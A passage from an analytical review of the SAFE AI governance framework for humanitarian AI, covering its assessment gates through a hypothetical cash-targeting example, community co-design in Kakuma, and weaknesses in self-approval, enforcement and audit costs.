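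At the first gate, the agency would have to describe its problem without mentioning AI. "We cannot visit 10,000 families before winter" would be enough if its existing needs assessments supported it. The agency would then have to address consent. Because the families gave their details to receive aid, it must tell them that the details will also be used in a model and let them opt out without penalty. A caseworker would have to assess those who opt out. Otherwise they would lose the cash, and the project could be refused on another ground, that it significantly affects people who cannot opt out.

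The second gate concerns the design and whom it might miss. McElhinney and colleagues give the example of a score based partly on employment and reported mobility. It underrates the needs of disabled people who have jobs, because none of its variables measures the extra costs of disability. The agency would also need evidence that affected families had shaped the design, and a working way for families to challenge their rankings.

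At the third gate, the agency would test the finished model, and an overall average could mislead it. Suppose the model finds 2,400 of the 3,000 neediest families (80%). It might find 2,250 of the 2,700 families without a disabled member (83%) but only 150 of the 300 with one (50%). SAFE AI calls for results broken down by group, which would reveal this gap, but only if the agency collects enough data. Someone has to visit families and judge their need independently of the model. Among 300 families chosen at random, only about nine would be among the neediest and include a disabled person. The agency would have to seek out more such families, a decision much like those in Mazumder's early work on the value of evidence.

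After launch, the agency would formally review the model at least every three months. It would also have to review it immediately if, for example, fighting displaced thousands more people and phone use was no longer a sensible guide to need. If the agency could not detect and correct the exclusion of disabled people, the project would have to stop under the third red line.

A tool that summarises internal meeting notes needs far less. It belongs in tier 1, so a small team could complete the first assessment and the short Card in a day or two. Staff would keep personal data out of it and spot-check the summaries. Because the tool generates text, someone should also review a selection of its output every month. But even an internal tool moves up a tier if the notes are about individual cases and caseworkers use the summaries to decide whom to visit, because it then affects who gets help.

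### What affected people can decide

Co-design means designing a system with the people it affects and giving them a real say, including over whether to build it. The project team sought such people's views early, working with FilmAid Kenya and local facilitators to hold focus groups with 193 people in Kenya's Kakuma refugee camp and the nearby Kalobeyei settlement in December 2024. The main obstacle to meaningful participation was the unequal power between aid agencies and the people who depend on them, rather than a lack of knowledge about AI. Participants had reason to be sceptical, since organisations had sometimes asked for residents' views and then ignored them.

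McElhinney and colleagues admit that genuine co-design is rare in the sector. They tell agencies to pay participants, start co-design before deciding to use AI, and treat consultation that gives participants no real authority as a governance failure. In tier 3, an agency that cannot achieve co-design should not deploy the system.

These are strong rules, but they conflict with others in the same framework. Communities are supposed to be able to require a system to pause or stop, but at the fourth gate a senior member of the agency's staff has authority over every outcome, including pausing and shutting down. If the two disagree, the agency will almost certainly win, because it controls the system and the money. The suggested timetable of one to two weeks is also a problem. A tier 2 project has to show that communities meaningfully shaped its design, and the guidance calls for several workshops,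 with translation and training. An agency that does all this in that time will probably produce the token participation that the guidance warns against.

### Who checks the agency?

McElhinney and colleagues insist that SAFE AI is not self-assessment, because the standards come from outside and every organisation produces comparable evidence. They also acknowledge that, for now, organisations monitor themselves and approve their own systems. The team that builds a system is not allowed to approve it, which helps, but both groups answer to the same leadership.

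The bigger weakness is that the organisation also decides what result is good enough. The framework provides the questions, but it leaves minimum tests and performance thresholds for humanitarian use to a planned second phase. In the cash example, the agency could discover that its model identifies only half of the neediest families with a disabled member, record that figure on the Card and declare it acceptable, although publishing the Card would at least let others object.

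The SAFE AI framework is also not binding, and its disclaimer rules out both legal obligations and certification. It suggests that donors can make it a condition of funding by asking agencies for the impact assessment and the Card, and by requiring them to shut down a system when they cannot reduce a harm. This is probably the most realistic way to enforce the framework, since agencies need the money. But the two Foreign Office directors who wrote the foreword urge other donors to align their expectations with SAFE AI without committing their own department to requiring it.

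The second phase would also create an independent audit body, which still needs investment. Its audits would be free for organisations in the Global South and cheaper than today's prices for others. McElhinney and colleagues cite a May 2025 industry estimate that a thorough outside assessment of one system takes about six weeks and costs £100,000 to £150,000. If each of the 3,000 families in the example received £300, one assessment would cost as much as the grants for roughly 330 to 500 families. Few agencies could justify this for a single round of payments, so the proposal to share the cost is right. In the meantime, a few hundred well-chosen home visits would probably catch the worst errors for much less.

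Until outside audits exist, an organisation can also use an assessment to shield itself from criticism. The paper partly invites this worry by promoting the Card as a way to protect the organisation if questions arise later. But it also treats a documented decision not to use AI as a success, and tells donors to look at whether safeguards work rather than whether the paperwork is complete. The best evidence that the gates can stop a project would be a record of projects that failed them. Yet organisations publish the Card just before launch, so there may be no public record of a project that stops at the first gate. Requiring organisations to publish refusals as well would be an easy improvement.

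No organisation appears to have published results from a pilot of SAFE AI or announced that it has adopted the framework, and there seems to be no detailed outside criticism. This is unsurprising, since the framework came out in May. Members of CDAC Network's Community of Practice test the tools and give feedback, so the first evidence of how the framework works in practice may come from them.
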